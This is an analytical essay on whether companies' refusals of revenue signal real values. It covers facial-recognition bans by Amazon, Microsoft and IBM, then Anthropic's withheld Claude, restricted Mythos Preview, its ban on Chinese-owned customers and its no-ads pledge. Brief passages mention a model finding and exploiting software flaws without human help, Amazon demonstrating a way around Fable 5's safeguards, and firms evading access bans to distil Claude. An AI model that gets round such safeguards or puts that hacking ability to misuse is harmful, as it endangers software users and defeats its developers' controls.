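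Amazon's ban is narrower than its 2020 announcement suggested. Under the 2026 service terms of AWS, Amazon's cloud division, the ban applies only to police departments that use Rekognition's face comparison feature in criminal investigations, and it exempts searches for missing persons. Another clause sets conditions for "Law Enforcement Agencies" that use the feature this way, such as training staff and making public disclosures, and it includes an FBI statement as an example of a disclosure. Amazon therefore seems not to count every law enforcement agency as a police department. When Computer Weekly asked whether the ban covered the FBI, Amazon replied that it had not relaxed the ban and that nothing in a Justice Department disclosure showed the FBI violating it.

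A former employee, Charles Forrest, has accused Amazon of breaking the ban. According to documents from his whistleblowing case in Britain, police there ran Rekognition against millions of mugshots. Amazon denies the accusation, and Biometric Update had not verified the documents when it published *AWS says it's keeping its word on cops' use of Rekognition*. If the allegation is true, the ban is even weaker evidence of Amazon's values than its small cost suggests.

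Microsoft has kept its ban and added to it. In June 2022 it began requiring new customers to apply for access to facial recognition, according to its *Responsible AI investments and safeguards for facial recognition*. In 2024 it banned facial recognition by or for American police on Azure OpenAI, the service through which it sells access to OpenAI's models, according to Quartz. The current policy, in Microsoft's *Transparency Note*, also forbids police anywhere in the world from using real-time facial recognition on mobile cameras to identify people in uncontrolled settings. The California agency had wanted to do essentially this, so Microsoft has turned its refusal of one request into a general rule that also covers markets outside its 2020 pledge.

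The policy still allows some law enforcement work, including identifying a suspect whom police have already arrested, where a government has authorised it. The ban on use by American police names state and local forces but not federal ones. Microsoft also sold police other surveillance tools. *Civil rights groups urge Microsoft to end NYPD partnership* (Vanian, 2020) reported that in June 2020, 18 activist and civil rights groups urged the company to stop working on the New York police department's Domain Awareness System, which they accused of enabling "warrantless spying". That partnership was existing business, unlike the sales Microsoft had just renounced.

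### IBM returns to face matching

IBM made the most sweeping announcement of the three companies, but it was also the first to sign a large contract that critics saw as breaking its word. In August 2020, two months after Krishna's letter, it won a £7 million contract to work on a British police data system. According to Biometric Update's *Home Office signs £7M deal with IBM to build controversial biometric database*, IBM would supply a platform for searching police databases, including matches made by an existing biometric algorithm.

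The following month, IBM described one-to-many matching, which compares one face with a whole database, as the kind of facial recognition most likely to be used for mass surveillance and racial profiling. Wilding revealed in *IBM promised to back off facial recognition* that IBM had agreed in June 2023 to build a platform for Britain's Home Office that would do one-to-many matching. The Home Office's award notice (2023) divides the project into five stages, beginning with fingerprints and ending with "facial matching for law enforcement". IBM beat one other bidder. Biometric Update's *IBM facial recognition contract provokes debate on specifics, and 'general purpose' fear* reports that the contract runs for five years, with an option of three more, and that its listed value of £65.7 million was later corrected to £54.7 million.

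IBM told Wilding that it still didn't offer general-purpose facial recognition, and that the new platform could not process video, which is typically needed to pick faces out of a crowd. This distinction is real, and Krishna's letter allowed for it. But Amnesty International's Matt Mahmoudi argued that no form of one-to-many matching is compatible with human rights law. IBM's own description from 2020 also makes it hard to argue that the company considered such matching harmless.

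IBM's acceptance of the contract puts a rough upper limit on how much money it would have given up to avoid such work. If it expected to keep 15 percent of the £54.7 million as profit, turning the contract down would have cost it about £8 million, less the value of any goodwill it earned by refusing. The limit would be higher if refusing had endangered other Home Office business, such as the £6 million contract for 2024 to 2026 to maintain IBM software in the Home Office's biometric systems (Contracts Finder, 2024). IBM also may not have been able to bid for the fingerprint work alone. Even so, it accepted closely related work that paid well after giving up a facial recognition business that brought in little money.

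## Models held back from release: Claude in 2022 and Mythos Preview in 2026

IBM, Amazon and Microsoft turned away one kind of customer and went on selling to others. A lab can also give up revenue by keeping a finished model from almost everyone. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, has done this twice. In 2022 it kept its first chatbot, Claude, private, and few people outside the company knew. In 2026 it announced that a new model, Mythos Preview, was too dangerous to sell freely.

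### A chatbot that stayed in the lab

According to Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023), the company trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and decided to use it for safety research rather than release it. Perrigo's *Inside Anthropic*, a Time profile based partly on interviews with Dario Amodei, dates the decision to that summer, when Anthropic had about 50 staff. Amodei feared that releasing Claude would set off a race to build bigger and perhaps more dangerous systems.

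OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023. In a podcast interview reported by NDTV, Amodei called the delay "very commercially expensive" and said it was probably why Anthropic lost the lead in consumer AI.

### CSET's praise and the quarrel at OpenAI

The main argument for treating the delay as a costly signal comes from the 2023 CSET report that applied four kinds of costly signal to AI. In it, Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued that Anthropic had made its commitment to safety more believable by holding Claude back and giving up future revenue. In their view, Anthropic wanted to promote responsible habits across the industry, not to win the money back later through a larger market share.

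They thought the system card OpenAI published with GPT-4, a report on the model's abilities and risks, did less to show a commitment to safety. They also linked ChatGPT's release to a race among companies to cut corners. The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle* quotes them as saying that Anthropic had shown its willingness to avoid "exactly the kind of frantic corner-cutting" that the release seemed to encourage.

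Toner was on OpenAI's board at the time. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, complained in an email that the report put OpenAI at risk while the Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a New York Times story relayed by Futurism. Toner later said that Altman had lied to other directors to push her off the board, Fortune (2024) reported. The Decoder, relaying the New Yorker, reports that directors compared accounts and concluded that Altman had misrepresented each director's views to the others. Altman reportedly admitted to being "ham-fisted" but denied being manipulative, and considered the episode a normal boardroom debate.

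The board fired Altman in November 2023. He returned within five days, and Toner lost her seat. The report was not the only cause of his dismissal, since Toner said the directors who fired him had lost trust in him over several years.

The quarrel suggests that a reputation for restraint had become valuable by late 2023, because Altman was worried about how a regulator would interpret the comparison. It is not evidence of Anthropic's motives in 2022. Anthropic could hardly have predicted then that a director of its main competitor would praise it in print, so that praise should add very little to B, the reward Anthropic expected for refusing.

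### The cost as it looked in 2022

Perrigo's estimate that the delay likely cost Anthropic billions of dollars relies on ChatGPT's success, which surprised even OpenAI. Khaleej Times' *How ChatGPT kicked off an AI arms race* reports that some OpenAI employees had doubted the project would succeed, and that a chatbot Meta released a few months earlier had flopped. Suppose Anthropic's executives thought an early launch had a 5 percent chance of earning an extra $2 billion in profit, and would otherwise earn nothing extra. Waiting then had an expected cost of $100 million, a lot for a company of 50 people but a twentieth of the $2 billion it would seem to have cost in hindsight.

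Anthropic may have been more optimistic about chatbots than the sceptics at OpenAI were. If its executives feared that releasing Claude would start a race, they must have expected it to impress competitors and investors, and probably customers too. A critic who says the delay cost Anthropic little because nobody expected chatbots to sell must therefore also doubt the company's stated motive.

There is some evidence that Claude was not ready to sell in the summer of 2022. Amodei said that Anthropic felt free to release its own model once ChatGPT was out, but the launch took more than three months. If Anthropic had needed as long that summer, Claude would have come out only slightly before ChatGPT, and Anthropic would have given up a much shorter head start by waiting. On the other hand, Anthropic may have been slow because it had spent the year on safety research instead of preparing a product,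 in which case the slow launch was part of the sacrifice.

Other labs were also waiting. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic vs. OpenAI* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that OpenAI was developing similar assistants in 2022 and at one point considered launching one in March 2023. A profit-led lab in Anthropic's position might therefore also have held back for several months just to improve the product.

Anthropic's funding may have made waiting easier. The cryptocurrency firm FTX had invested $500 million, and several early backers had ties to effective altruism, a movement whose members were among the first to worry about catastrophic risks from AI. Such investors might have approved of the delay. But Perrigo describes Anthropic as the least well-funded of the companies building the most advanced models, so it had more use for early revenue than its competitors did.

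Anthropic can't have held Claude back to win public approval, because the public didn't know about the decision. If a principled lab would have held Claude back 70 percent of the time and a profit-led lab 40 percent, an observer who saw a 30 percent chance that Anthropic was principled should raise it to 43 percent after learning of the delay. The 40 percent is a guess, but it should not be much lower, because OpenAI also had unreleased assistants at the time.

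### Learning of it late

Anthropic's restraint was meant to prevent a race, but it did not reassure OpenAI. Four people told Reuters that rumours of Anthropic's chatbot reached Altman in mid-November 2022 and that he ordered staff to release a competing product as fast as possible. OpenAI released ChatGPT two weeks later. Evidently, Altman either hadn't heard that Anthropic was holding its chatbot back or didn't expect that to last.

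A public promise not to launch first might have reassured OpenAI, especially if Anthropic had agreed to pay a penalty for breaking it. But every competitor would also have learned from the promise that chatbots were worth racing to build. Amodei thinks the delay probably gained the world a few months. That may be true if the alternative was a summer launch, but Anthropic's unreleased chatbot also seems to have led OpenAI to release ChatGPT earlier than it had been considering.

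Customers and officials could not learn anything from the delay until Anthropic disclosed it briefly in its essay of 8 March 2023. Anthropic revealed the delay itself, in the month it launched Claude and began looking for customers, so the case only slightly resembles signal burying, in which a sender lets only some observers discover a good deed. Anthropic's later retellings are cheap talk about why it waited. The Reuters interviews support its claim that the chatbot existed before ChatGPT, but they can't confirm the motive.

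Anyone judging the delayed release years later also has to allow for type shift. If a principled lab has a 10 percent chance each year of becoming profit-led, an observer who put the probability that Anthropic was principled at 43 percent in 2022 should put it at 28 percent four years later. Without the evidence from the delayed release, the estimate would have fallen from 30 to 20 percent. The delay is still some evidence about Anthropic in 2026, but the decision was made when the company had 50 people and had never sold a chatbot.

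### A model too dangerous to sell freely

In March 2026, a data leak revealed that Anthropic had built a far more capable model, Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic explained in its *System Card* (2026), published on 7 April, that it would not make the model generally available, largely because of the model's hacking ability. In tests, the model had found and exploited flaws in major operating systems and web browsers without human help, including flaws unknown to the software's makers.

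Anthropic instead offered the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing, so they could find and fix flaws before attackers had similar tools. Early reports put the number of participants at about 40. Anthropic's *Claude Project Glasswing* names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and mentions more than 40 others. The terms limited participants to using the model for cybersecurity.

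Anthropic had recently dropped its Responsible Scaling Policy's pledge to pause development, and it stated in a footnote to the Mythos Preview system card that the policy did not require it to withhold the model. Because the restriction was voluntary, it is better evidence of Anthropic's values than compliance with a binding rule would have been, but Anthropic could also lift it whenever it chose.

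### What partners paid and what Anthropic lost

Partners paid $25 per million tokens the model read and $125 per million it wrote. (A token is a short piece of text, often part of a word.) Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free usage and gave $4 million to organisations that secure open-source software. The table compares the cost of a hypothetical security scan at these prices and at those of Anthropic's other models, assuming the model reads 10 billion tokens and writes 1 billion.

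| Model | Price per million tokens read / written | Cost of the scan |
|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, sold to everyone | $5 / $25 | $75,000 |
| Mythos Preview, partners only | $25 / $125 | $375,000 |
| Fable 5, sold to everyone from June | $10 / $50 | $150,000 |

Anthropic has not said how much revenue it deferred, but the amount can be roughly estimated. Nolan (2026) reports in *What Anthropic’s too-dangerous-to-release AI model means for its upcoming IPO* that Anthropic was selling at a rate of $30 billion a year in April. If a general release would have raised sales by 5 percent, Anthropic deferred about $260 million in revenue over the nine weeks before it released a public version, or roughly $100 million in profit at a 40 percent margin. If the free usage cost Anthropic half its list price, the decision cost about $155 million in total, before counting any reward.

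Anthropic was worth about $380 billion, so a rise of 0.05 percent in its value would have covered that loss. If a general release would have raised sales by 50 percent instead, the loss would have been about $1.1 billion, or 0.3 percent of the company's value. Executives could plausibly have expected the restriction to pay for itself, though nobody outside the company knows what they forecast.

### Chips, lawsuits and a share sale

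The best-supported commercial explanation is that Anthropic lacked the computing power to sell Mythos Preview widely. The Information reported that Anthropic, in a draft blog post it accidentally made public, called the model "very expensive" to serve and said it would have to become "much more efficient before any general release". Anthropic's existing products were becoming less reliable because its servers couldn't keep up with demand. Richard Whaling, a researcher at the cybersecurity startup Charlemagne Labs, told Nolan that he shared Anthropic's worries about misuse but suspected the company was also short of chips.

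*Anthropic's Capacity Pinch Cracks the Door for OpenAI* (Lee, 2026) reports that Anthropic has said its motive was purely safety. This claim is hard to reconcile with the leaked draft, and it goes further than the system card, in which Anthropic attributed the decision "largely" to the model's hacking ability.

However, a shortage of chips doesn't explain whom Anthropic chose to serve. A profit-led lab with too few chips would have sold access to the highest bidders, for any lawful purpose. Anthropic limited the model to defensive work and gave away much of the access. The shortage better explains why the restriction was cheap. If paying customers were already using every chip, moving some to Mythos Preview would have meant selling less of something else, so Anthropic gave up less profit than the price list suggests.

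Fear of lawsuits could also have persuaded a profit-led lab to hold back. If executives saw a 1 percent chance that a general release would lead to $10 billion in damages and penalties, avoiding that risk would have been worth $100 million. But this explanation is an inference, and Anthropic's openness counts somewhat against it. A company worried mainly about lawsuits would have had reason not to publish a detailed account of its product's dangers, because lawyers could quote it if anything later went wrong.

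Publicity was a more certain benefit. Paulo Shakarian, an AI professor at Syracuse University, told Nolan that Project Glasswing was good for Anthropic's brand and would appeal to the security chiefs of large companies. Anthropic was also reportedly preparing to go public, and it announced on 1 June that it had filed the first paperwork. A company that says its model is too powerful to release also implies to investors that it is ahead of its competitors.

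The share sale also gave Anthropic a reason to sell the model. Investors valued the company at $380 billion, about 13 times its annual sales rate, so higher sales before the listing could have been worth far more than the immediate profit. A short delay let Anthropic benefit from the publicity and still show investors the revenue, but a long delay would have been much harder to explain as a way to raise the share price.

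Some of the publicity would have been undeserved if Anthropic had exaggerated the danger. Lee mentions outside analysis suggesting that the model was less of an advance than advertised. But Anthropic said that partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by June, which suggests that the danger was not exaggerated. Even if the danger was real, a profit-led lab could also have restricted the model, fearing the legal consequences of release and enjoying the publicity. The flaws are therefore better evidence that the restriction was justified than of Anthropic's motive for it.

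### Release after nine weeks

On 2 June Anthropic extended the programme to about 150 more organisations. Its *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) said that a general release would need highly robust safeguards against misuse, which neither Anthropic nor, as far as it knew, any other developer had yet built. A week later Anthropic released Fable 5, a public version of a Mythos-class model, and gave its existing partners Mythos 5, the same model with fewer restrictions.

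Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reports that Fable 5 passes risky requests on subjects such as hacking and biology to the weaker Opus 4.8. Anthropic's head of product, Dianne Penn, admitted that this would block some legitimate work at first. These limits may explain the apparent contradiction with the 2 June post. Anthropic had wanted safeguards precise enough to let defenders use the model's full hacking ability while stopping attackers, but settled for a cruder filter that kept most of that ability from both.

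Critics can reasonably point to the date, because the release came just over a week after the share-sale filing. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, reports Penn saying that Anthropic released the model because it had become more confident in its safeguards. The timing fits both explanations and a third, that Anthropic had finally made the model cheap enough to serve. Fable 5 cost 60 percent less than Mythos Preview.

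Not every restriction on Fable 5 involved a sacrifice. Anthropic also limited the model's help with developing advanced AI models, saying it was worried about accelerating progress. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* notes that critics suspected Anthropic of wanting to avoid helping its competitors. A lab led by profit would have had that same motive, so the limit is almost no evidence of Anthropic's values.

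Three days after the release, the US Commerce Department placed Fable 5 and Mythos 5 under export controls, which barred foreign nationals from using them even inside the United States. Anthropic had no way to check its users' citizenship, so it shut off access. The government apparently acted on a report from Amazon that someone could get around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the demonstration found only minor, known flaws that other public models could also find. Critics answered that the safeguards had still failed, and that a more determined attacker might use the method to find more serious flaws.

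After the order, Anthropic could not lawfully keep selling to everyone, so the revenue it lost was not the result of a refusal. But if labs come to expect government restrictions when they call a model dangerous, such warnings should become rarer and more informative, as refusals do when governments punish them. The restrictions on Fable did not last. *How to Use Claude Mythos*, on the personal website mythos.one, dates the general release of Fable's successor, Fable 5.1, to 1 September and lists Mythos 5.1 as still limited to vetted organisations.

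### Whether a partial, paid delay is a refusal

Anthropic's decision not to sell Mythos Preview to the public counts as a refusal because the company turned down revenue it could have earned and gave an ethical reason. Charging partners for access and ending the delay after nine weeks reduced what Anthropic gave up, but the decision was still a refusal. Anthropic sacrificed the profit from general sales during those weeks, plus any customers who went elsewhere for good, rather than the full value of the model.

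Since June, Anthropic has continued to turn down ordinary customers who want the model's full hacking ability, and it loses sales as long as the limits remain. But at launch, Anthropic said that at least 95 percent of Fable sessions ran without sending any request to the weaker model, so most customers lost little.

OpenAI's behaviour suggests that a profit-led lab might have made a similar decision. Nolan reported in April that OpenAI was also planning a restricted release, for a product with advanced hacking capabilities. By June, according to Axios, it was giving unrestricted access to its cyber-capable models only to vetted researchers, government partners and companies. OpenAI may have acted on its own scruples or copied an approach that had worked well for Anthropic. Either way, customers, officials and insurers were likely to reward caution about such models by then.

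OpenAI also initially withheld its GPT-2 model in 2019, for fear that people would use it to generate convincing fake text, but three years later it rushed out ChatGPT. Amodei left OpenAI between the two decisions, so the change may be a case of type shift.

If a principled lab would have restricted Mythos Preview 90 percent of the time and a profit-led lab 65 percent, the decision should raise an observer's belief that Anthropic is principled from 30 to 37 percent. The 2022 delay should raise it by more, even though far fewer people heard about it and Anthropic probably gave up less money. Anthropic had little prospect of public credit for waiting in 2022, whereas in 2026 it could expect admiring customers, fewer legal risks and attention from investors, and it may not have had the chips to sell the model widely anyway.

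## Anthropic's refusal of Chinese-owned customers in 2025 and of advertising in 2026

Anthropic also gave up revenue in September 2025, when it barred companies with majority owners in China and certain other countries, and in February 2026, when it promised to keep Claude free of advertising. Both decisions suited its commercial strategy, so a lab with no scruples might have made them too.

### Customers barred by ownership

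Anthropic already refused to serve companies based in China, Russia, North Korea and Iran, according to Dawn's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025). But a Chinese company could still buy access to Claude through a subsidiary in a country such as Singapore. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) closed that route by excluding any company more than 50 percent owned, directly or indirectly, by firms from unsupported regions, wherever it operates. OODA Loop's *Anthropic to stop selling AI services to majority Chinese-owned groups* lists ByteDance, Tencent and Alibaba among the companies the rule could affect.

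Anthropic's main stated reason was national security. It argued that authoritarian governments can legally compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, even if their employees would rather not. A subsidiary abroad might therefore use Claude to build something that ended up serving a hostile military. Anthropic's commercial reason was that such companies could train their own models on Claude's answers, a technique called distillation, and then compete with technology companies in the United States and allied countries.

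Anthropic's ban on Chinese-controlled firms would cost it hundreds of millions of dollars in revenue, according to TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025). The estimate appears to be Anthropic's own, since Semafor's *Anthropic blocks sales of AI to Chinese firms* (2025) reports that an Anthropic executive discussed the effect on revenue with the Financial Times. A loss of $200 million a year would equal about 4 percent of Anthropic's 2025 revenue of $4.585 billion (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic's IPO filing shows $16.3bn of revenue*). At a 40 percent margin, it would reduce annual profit by $80 million.

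A fast-growing company can lose much more in market value than in profit. Anthropic was worth $183 billion at the time, about 40 times its 2025 revenue. If investors valued sales to Chinese-owned customers at the same rate as other sales, losing them reduced the company's value by $8 billion. Investors probably valued those sales at a discount, because the American government might have stopped them anyway. If they valued them at a quarter of the usual rate, the loss was $2 billion, and Anthropic would have recovered it if the rule raised the company's value by just over 1 percent in other ways.

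### Rewards that need no applause

A lab can gain from refusing Chinese-owned customers by weakening a competitor or pleasing a government, and the reward B in the refusal model includes every gain the lab expects. The decision can still look more selfless than a popular one, because few consumers will switch chatbots over a lab turning away a Chinese-owned bank.

Suppose a Chinese competitor's copy of Claude would reduce Anthropic's value by $10 billion. If the rule lowered the chance of a successful copy by 20 percentage points, it would be worth $2 billion to Anthropic, enough to cover the loss in the example. If it lowered the chance by only 5 points, it would be worth $500 million, and Anthropic would have needed another reason to adopt it.

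Rewards of this kind don't depend on what anyone thinks of the lab's values. In Bénabou and Tirole's model, a good deed earns less credit as observers come to suspect that anyone would have done it. But a competitor that can't use Claude is just as handicapped if people think Anthropic is cynical. An official who wants Chinese companies to fall behind gets the same result whether the lab is sincere or calculating, and can reward it either way with contracts or favourable regulation. An observer who looks only for public applause will therefore underestimate B.

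Anthropic had reasons to want favour in Washington. It had won a Pentagon contract two months before the refusal, and it used the announcement of the refusal to argue for strong export controls, which would slow its Chinese competitors. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Clamps Down on AI Services for Chinese-Owned Firms* (2025) notes that Amodei had publicly advocated technology sanctions on China. Selling Claude to Chinese-owned companies would have made that campaign look hypocritical. But we would expect the same campaign from someone who sincerely feared Chinese AI. The government's later decision to label Anthropic a supply-chain risk doesn't settle whether the company was seeking favour, because executives could hardly have predicted it in 2025.

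The commercial explanation has weaknesses. TRT World describes the rule as the first public move by a major American AI company to block customers because of foreign ownership. A Chinese developer that lost access to Claude could still try to copy a model from OpenAI or Google, so Anthropic bore the whole cost of a rule that would protect it much better if its competitors adopted it too. A profit-led lab would have had reason to wait until they did, or until a law bound everyone.

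The rule is also broader than it would need to be just to prevent copying. In a post reprinted in Tom's Guide's *'So clearly dishonest'* (2026), Altman complained that Anthropic blocks OpenAI from using its coding product. If he is right, Anthropic can block individual competitors, so it could have barred Chinese AI developers and kept selling to Chinese-owned hotels and carmakers. But a general rule is simpler to enforce, and a hotel group might pass its access on to an AI developer.

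### A ban with leaks

Ant Group and ByteDance reportedly got around the ban by using overseas entities and cloud services, according to *Anthropic tightens controls as Chinese firms route around Claude restrictions* (Chang, July 2026). By then, Anthropic had accused companies affiliated with Alibaba of distilling Claude on a massive scale, according to *Anthropic closes loopholes allowing Chinese access to Claude AI* (The News International, 2026). Anthropic responded to the evasion by stepping up detection.

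These leaks made the refusal both less costly and less effective. Anthropic presumably still earned money from some of the customers it had renounced, and its competitors kept some of the access it wanted to deny them. Executives must have expected some evasion in 2025, since they introduced the rule because companies were evading the previous one.

The tighter enforcement is some evidence that Anthropic meant what it said, because a lab that only wanted credit for a ban could have ignored the workarounds and kept the revenue. But by July Anthropic also had a stronger commercial motive to enforce the ban, because it had concluded that competitors were copying its models.

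Anthropic has kept the rule even as the revenue it gives up has grown. By Rijo's figures, its revenue was $11.555 billion in the second quarter of 2026, or about $46 billion a year. If Chinese-owned customers would still have supplied 4 percent of sales, the ban was by then costing Anthropic about $2 billion a year, ten times the original amount. In October, Anthropic's *2026 Usage Policy update* (2026) announced a revised policy that kept the ownership rule. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Makes Location and Ownership Key to Claude Access* reports that access from an unsupported region can now trigger an identity check. Some users said they lost their accounts after verifying with a Chinese passport, while others said they could still use Claude.

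If a principled lab had a 70 percent chance of adopting the ownership rule and a profit-led lab had a 45 percent chance, an observer who thought it 30 percent likely that Anthropic was principled should raise that estimate to 40 percent. The 45 percent figure would be lower if differences in business could not explain why other labs acted differently, but Anthropic may have had more to lose from copying than its competitors did. The rule concerns an aversion to strengthening the Chinese state and its companies, which is weak evidence of how Anthropic would treat its own users or respond to a request from the American government.

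### Two arguments about advertising

OpenAI announced on 16 January 2026 that it would test advertisements in ChatGPT. The company argued in *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) that ads would let more people use its tools without paying or with fewer limits. Adults in the United States would see ads if they used the free version or Go, an $8-a-month subscription. More expensive subscriptions would stay ad-free.

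OpenAI also promised that ads would not influence ChatGPT's answers. The ads would be clearly labelled and appear below an answer, but not near topics such as health or politics. Advertisers would not see users' conversations, and OpenAI would not try to maximise the time people spent in ChatGPT.

Anthropic took the opposite position on 4 February, promising in *Claude is a space to think* that users would see no sponsored links beside their conversations and that advertisers would not influence Claude's answers. It argued that people tell a chatbot more than they would type into a search engine, often about sensitive matters. Someone who mentions trouble sleeping, for instance, should get advice about the likely causes from an assistant with no incentive to sell them anything.

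Anthropic objected even to ads that stay separate from the answers, because they give a company a reason to keep people chatting even though the most useful conversation may be a short one. It added that developers still don't fully understand how the goals they set for a model affect its behaviour, so an advertising incentive could have unpredictable results. It also warned that companies tend to expand advertising once they depend on the revenue.

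Both arguments have some merit. A student who can't afford a subscription may be better off with a capable chatbot and a few ads than with strict limits on use. Anthropic acknowledged that its choice involved trade-offs and that other companies could reasonably decide differently. It proposed instead to help people who can't pay by improving the small models in its free version and possibly offering cheaper subscriptions. The aversion k measures only how much a lab would pay to avoid an act, so a lab could have a strong aversion to ads and still be mistaken about them.

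### The Super Bowl commercials

Anthropic released four commercials on the day it made the promise, two of them for broadcast during the Super Bowl that Sunday, according to Ars Technica's *OpenAI is hoppin' mad about Anthropic's new Super Bowl TV ads* (2026). In one, a young man asks a personal trainer how to get a six-pack quickly. The trainer answers like a chatbot, then recommends a brand of insoles and offers a discount code. Viewers who followed the news could guess that the target was ChatGPT, though the commercials did not name it.

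Altman said that the commercials were funny but "clearly dishonest", because OpenAI's main principle for ads ruled out what they showed. He also defended ads as a way to serve people who can't pay. He wrote that more people used ChatGPT for free in Texas than used Claude in the whole United States, so OpenAI had a "differently-shaped problem". He accused Anthropic of selling "an expensive product to rich people" and of wanting to control how others use AI and what business models they adopt.

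Altman was right that the commercials misrepresented OpenAI's stated plan. Anthropic's written argument was fairer because it addressed separate, labelled ads and explained why they might still do harm. But outsiders can't easily check OpenAI's promise that advertisers won't affect answers, and Anthropic's prediction that advertising tends to spread was about what OpenAI might do later.

By August, OpenAI had brought ads to more than 40 countries. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026) says that ads remain labelled and separate from answers, but that the company will explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users. This gives some support to Anthropic's prediction that advertising would expand, but none to the claim that ads have corrupted ChatGPT's answers. In March, OpenAI had reported that ads had no effect on its own measures of consumer trust.

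### What ads were worth to each company

Within 200 days of launch, OpenAI's advertising business was earning $1 billion a year, or about a dollar for each of ChatGPT's more than a billion weekly users, including those who saw no ads. EMARKETER's *Anthropic files to go public, testing investor appetite for enterprise AI* forecast that 5.4 percent of American internet users would use Claude weekly in 2026, compared with 30 percent for ChatGPT. If advertising revenue were proportional to audience, Claude could have earned about $180 million a year from ads.

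Altman's remark about Texas suggests a lower figure. Texas has about a tenth of the American population, so Claude's audience in February was probably less than a tenth of ChatGPT's free audience, which would make the ads worth $100 million or less. Ad prices at the time suggest a similar amount. OpenAI was asking about $60 per thousand views, according to PPC Land. If 10 million people had each seen five ads a week in Claude at that price, Anthropic would have taken in $156 million a year.

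| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Forecast share of US internet users using its chatbot weekly | 5.4% | 30% |
| Yearly revenue from ads | perhaps $100–180 million, if it sold them | $1 billion by August 2026 |
| Yearly profit given up by refusing, if half the revenue is profit | $50–90 million | $500 million |

Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses and developers. An analyst quoted in MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* said that Claude was "just not competitive" as a consumer product. Ad revenue of $180 million would have added about 4 percent to Anthropic's 2025 revenue, and less than half a percent to its revenue by the middle of 2026. Anthropic would also have had to build an advertising business from nothing.

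OpenAI's choice is therefore not good evidence that it cares less about the harms of advertising. Suppose each company would give up $300 million a year to keep ads out of its chatbot. Under the figures in the table, and with no reward for refusing, Anthropic would refuse ads and OpenAI would accept them, even though both are equally averse to them. OpenAI's decision sets only a high upper limit on its aversion.

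### What the commercials earned

Claude gained users after the Super Bowl, though estimates of how many depend on the starting point. Appfigures' *Claude's Super Bowl Bet Paid Off* found that Claude's downloads were 211 percent higher in the week of the game than in mid-January. Over the same period, ChatGPT's downloads fell by 2 percent and Gemini's by 12 percent, so a general rise in demand for chatbots doesn't explain the increase.

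The effect is much smaller when measured against the days just before the game. ContentGrip's *Claude’s no-ads message goes viral after Super Bowl jab at ChatGPT* reports, also from Appfigures data, that average daily downloads rose 32 percent, from 37,400 to 49,200. Claude climbed from 41st to 7th in the American App Store. EMARKETER's *Super Bowl ad boosts Anthropic’s Claude 11%* cites data from the bank BNP Paribas showing that daily users rose 11 percent and website visits 6.5 percent. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude reached first place only at the end of February, during Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon.

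The shorter comparison probably understates the campaign's effect, because the commercials were already online before the game and Altman had replied to them. The longer one probably overstates it, because Anthropic released a new model, Opus 4.6, at about the same time, and some people would have downloaded Claude for that reason.

Even so, new subscriptions alone may not have paid for the commercials, which PPC Land describes as a multimillion-dollar campaign. The increase of 11,800 downloads a day comes to 35,400 over the three days after the game. If one in twenty of those downloads led to a subscription at $240 a year, Anthropic would earn about $425,000 a year. It could also have hoped to impress business customers, recruits and investors, who don't show up in download figures.

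The money Anthropic spent on the commercials shouldn't count as a sacrifice for its principles. A profit-led lab would buy the same airtime if it expected the publicity to be worth more than the price. The promise to keep Claude free of ads could also be profitable without winning over most of ChatGPT's users. Forrester's *What Consumers Actually Think About Ads In ChatGPT* reports a survey in which 83 percent of 409 users of such tools said they would keep using free versions that carried ads. The remaining users might switch, and while they are a small group for OpenAI, they could be a large one relative to Claude's audience.

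### Refusing what the business didn't need

Selling ads would have earned Anthropic little and taken away a useful selling point, that its product is ad-free, so a lab motivated by profit would probably have refused too. If such a lab would have refused 80 percent of the time and a principled one 95 percent, an observer who saw a 30 percent chance that Anthropic is principled should raise that estimate to only 34 percent after its promise not to sell ads.

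A defender might reply that Anthropic didn't need the money because of its values. A lab that expects to be tempted by advertising can choose to sell to businesses from the start. On this view, the real sacrifice was the 2022 delay, which by Amodei's account probably lost Anthropic the lead in consumer AI. With a larger audience, it would have given up much more revenue by refusing ads in 2026.

This defence has some merit, but it treats the earlier decisions as the evidence of Anthropic's values. An observer who has already credited Anthropic for the 2022 delay shouldn't credit it again just because the delay later made ads less valuable. Selling to businesses also offered fast-growing revenue, so a lab that cared only about money could have made the same choice.

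The promise is more useful as a guide to what Anthropic will do. After mocking ads in front of a Super Bowl audience, Anthropic would face ridicule if it introduced them, much as CVS would have if it had gone back to selling cigarettes. This constrains Anthropic somewhat, but it left open the possibility of a change by saying it would explain its reasons if it ever needed to revisit the decision. It also wants Claude to handle purchases at users' request. The promise does not mention commissions on those purchases, which could give Anthropic some of the same incentives as ads.

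Anthropic had not changed its policy on advertising by late 2026. Rijo reports that the prospectus Anthropic filed in October for its share sale describes no advertising business. PROGRAMMATIC SPAIN's *Anthropic mantiene su rechazo a la publicidad* suggests that the listing and the company's large financial commitments could test that policy. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026) argues that Anthropic plays down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety in the prospectus. Any company trying to attract shareholders has a reason to do that, so it is only weak evidence that Anthropic is no longer willing to make them.

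New shareholders will also have limited power to change the policy. According to Mowshowitz, a special class of share lets the founders largely run the company indefinitely, so a change of owners is less likely to change the company's values. Ads would also do little to relieve the financial pressure, since the $180 million a year they might bring in is trivial next to Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power, which Mowshowitz puts at roughly $800 billion. Refusing ads probably won't cost Anthropic enough to be informative about its values until its free audience is closer in size to ChatGPT's.

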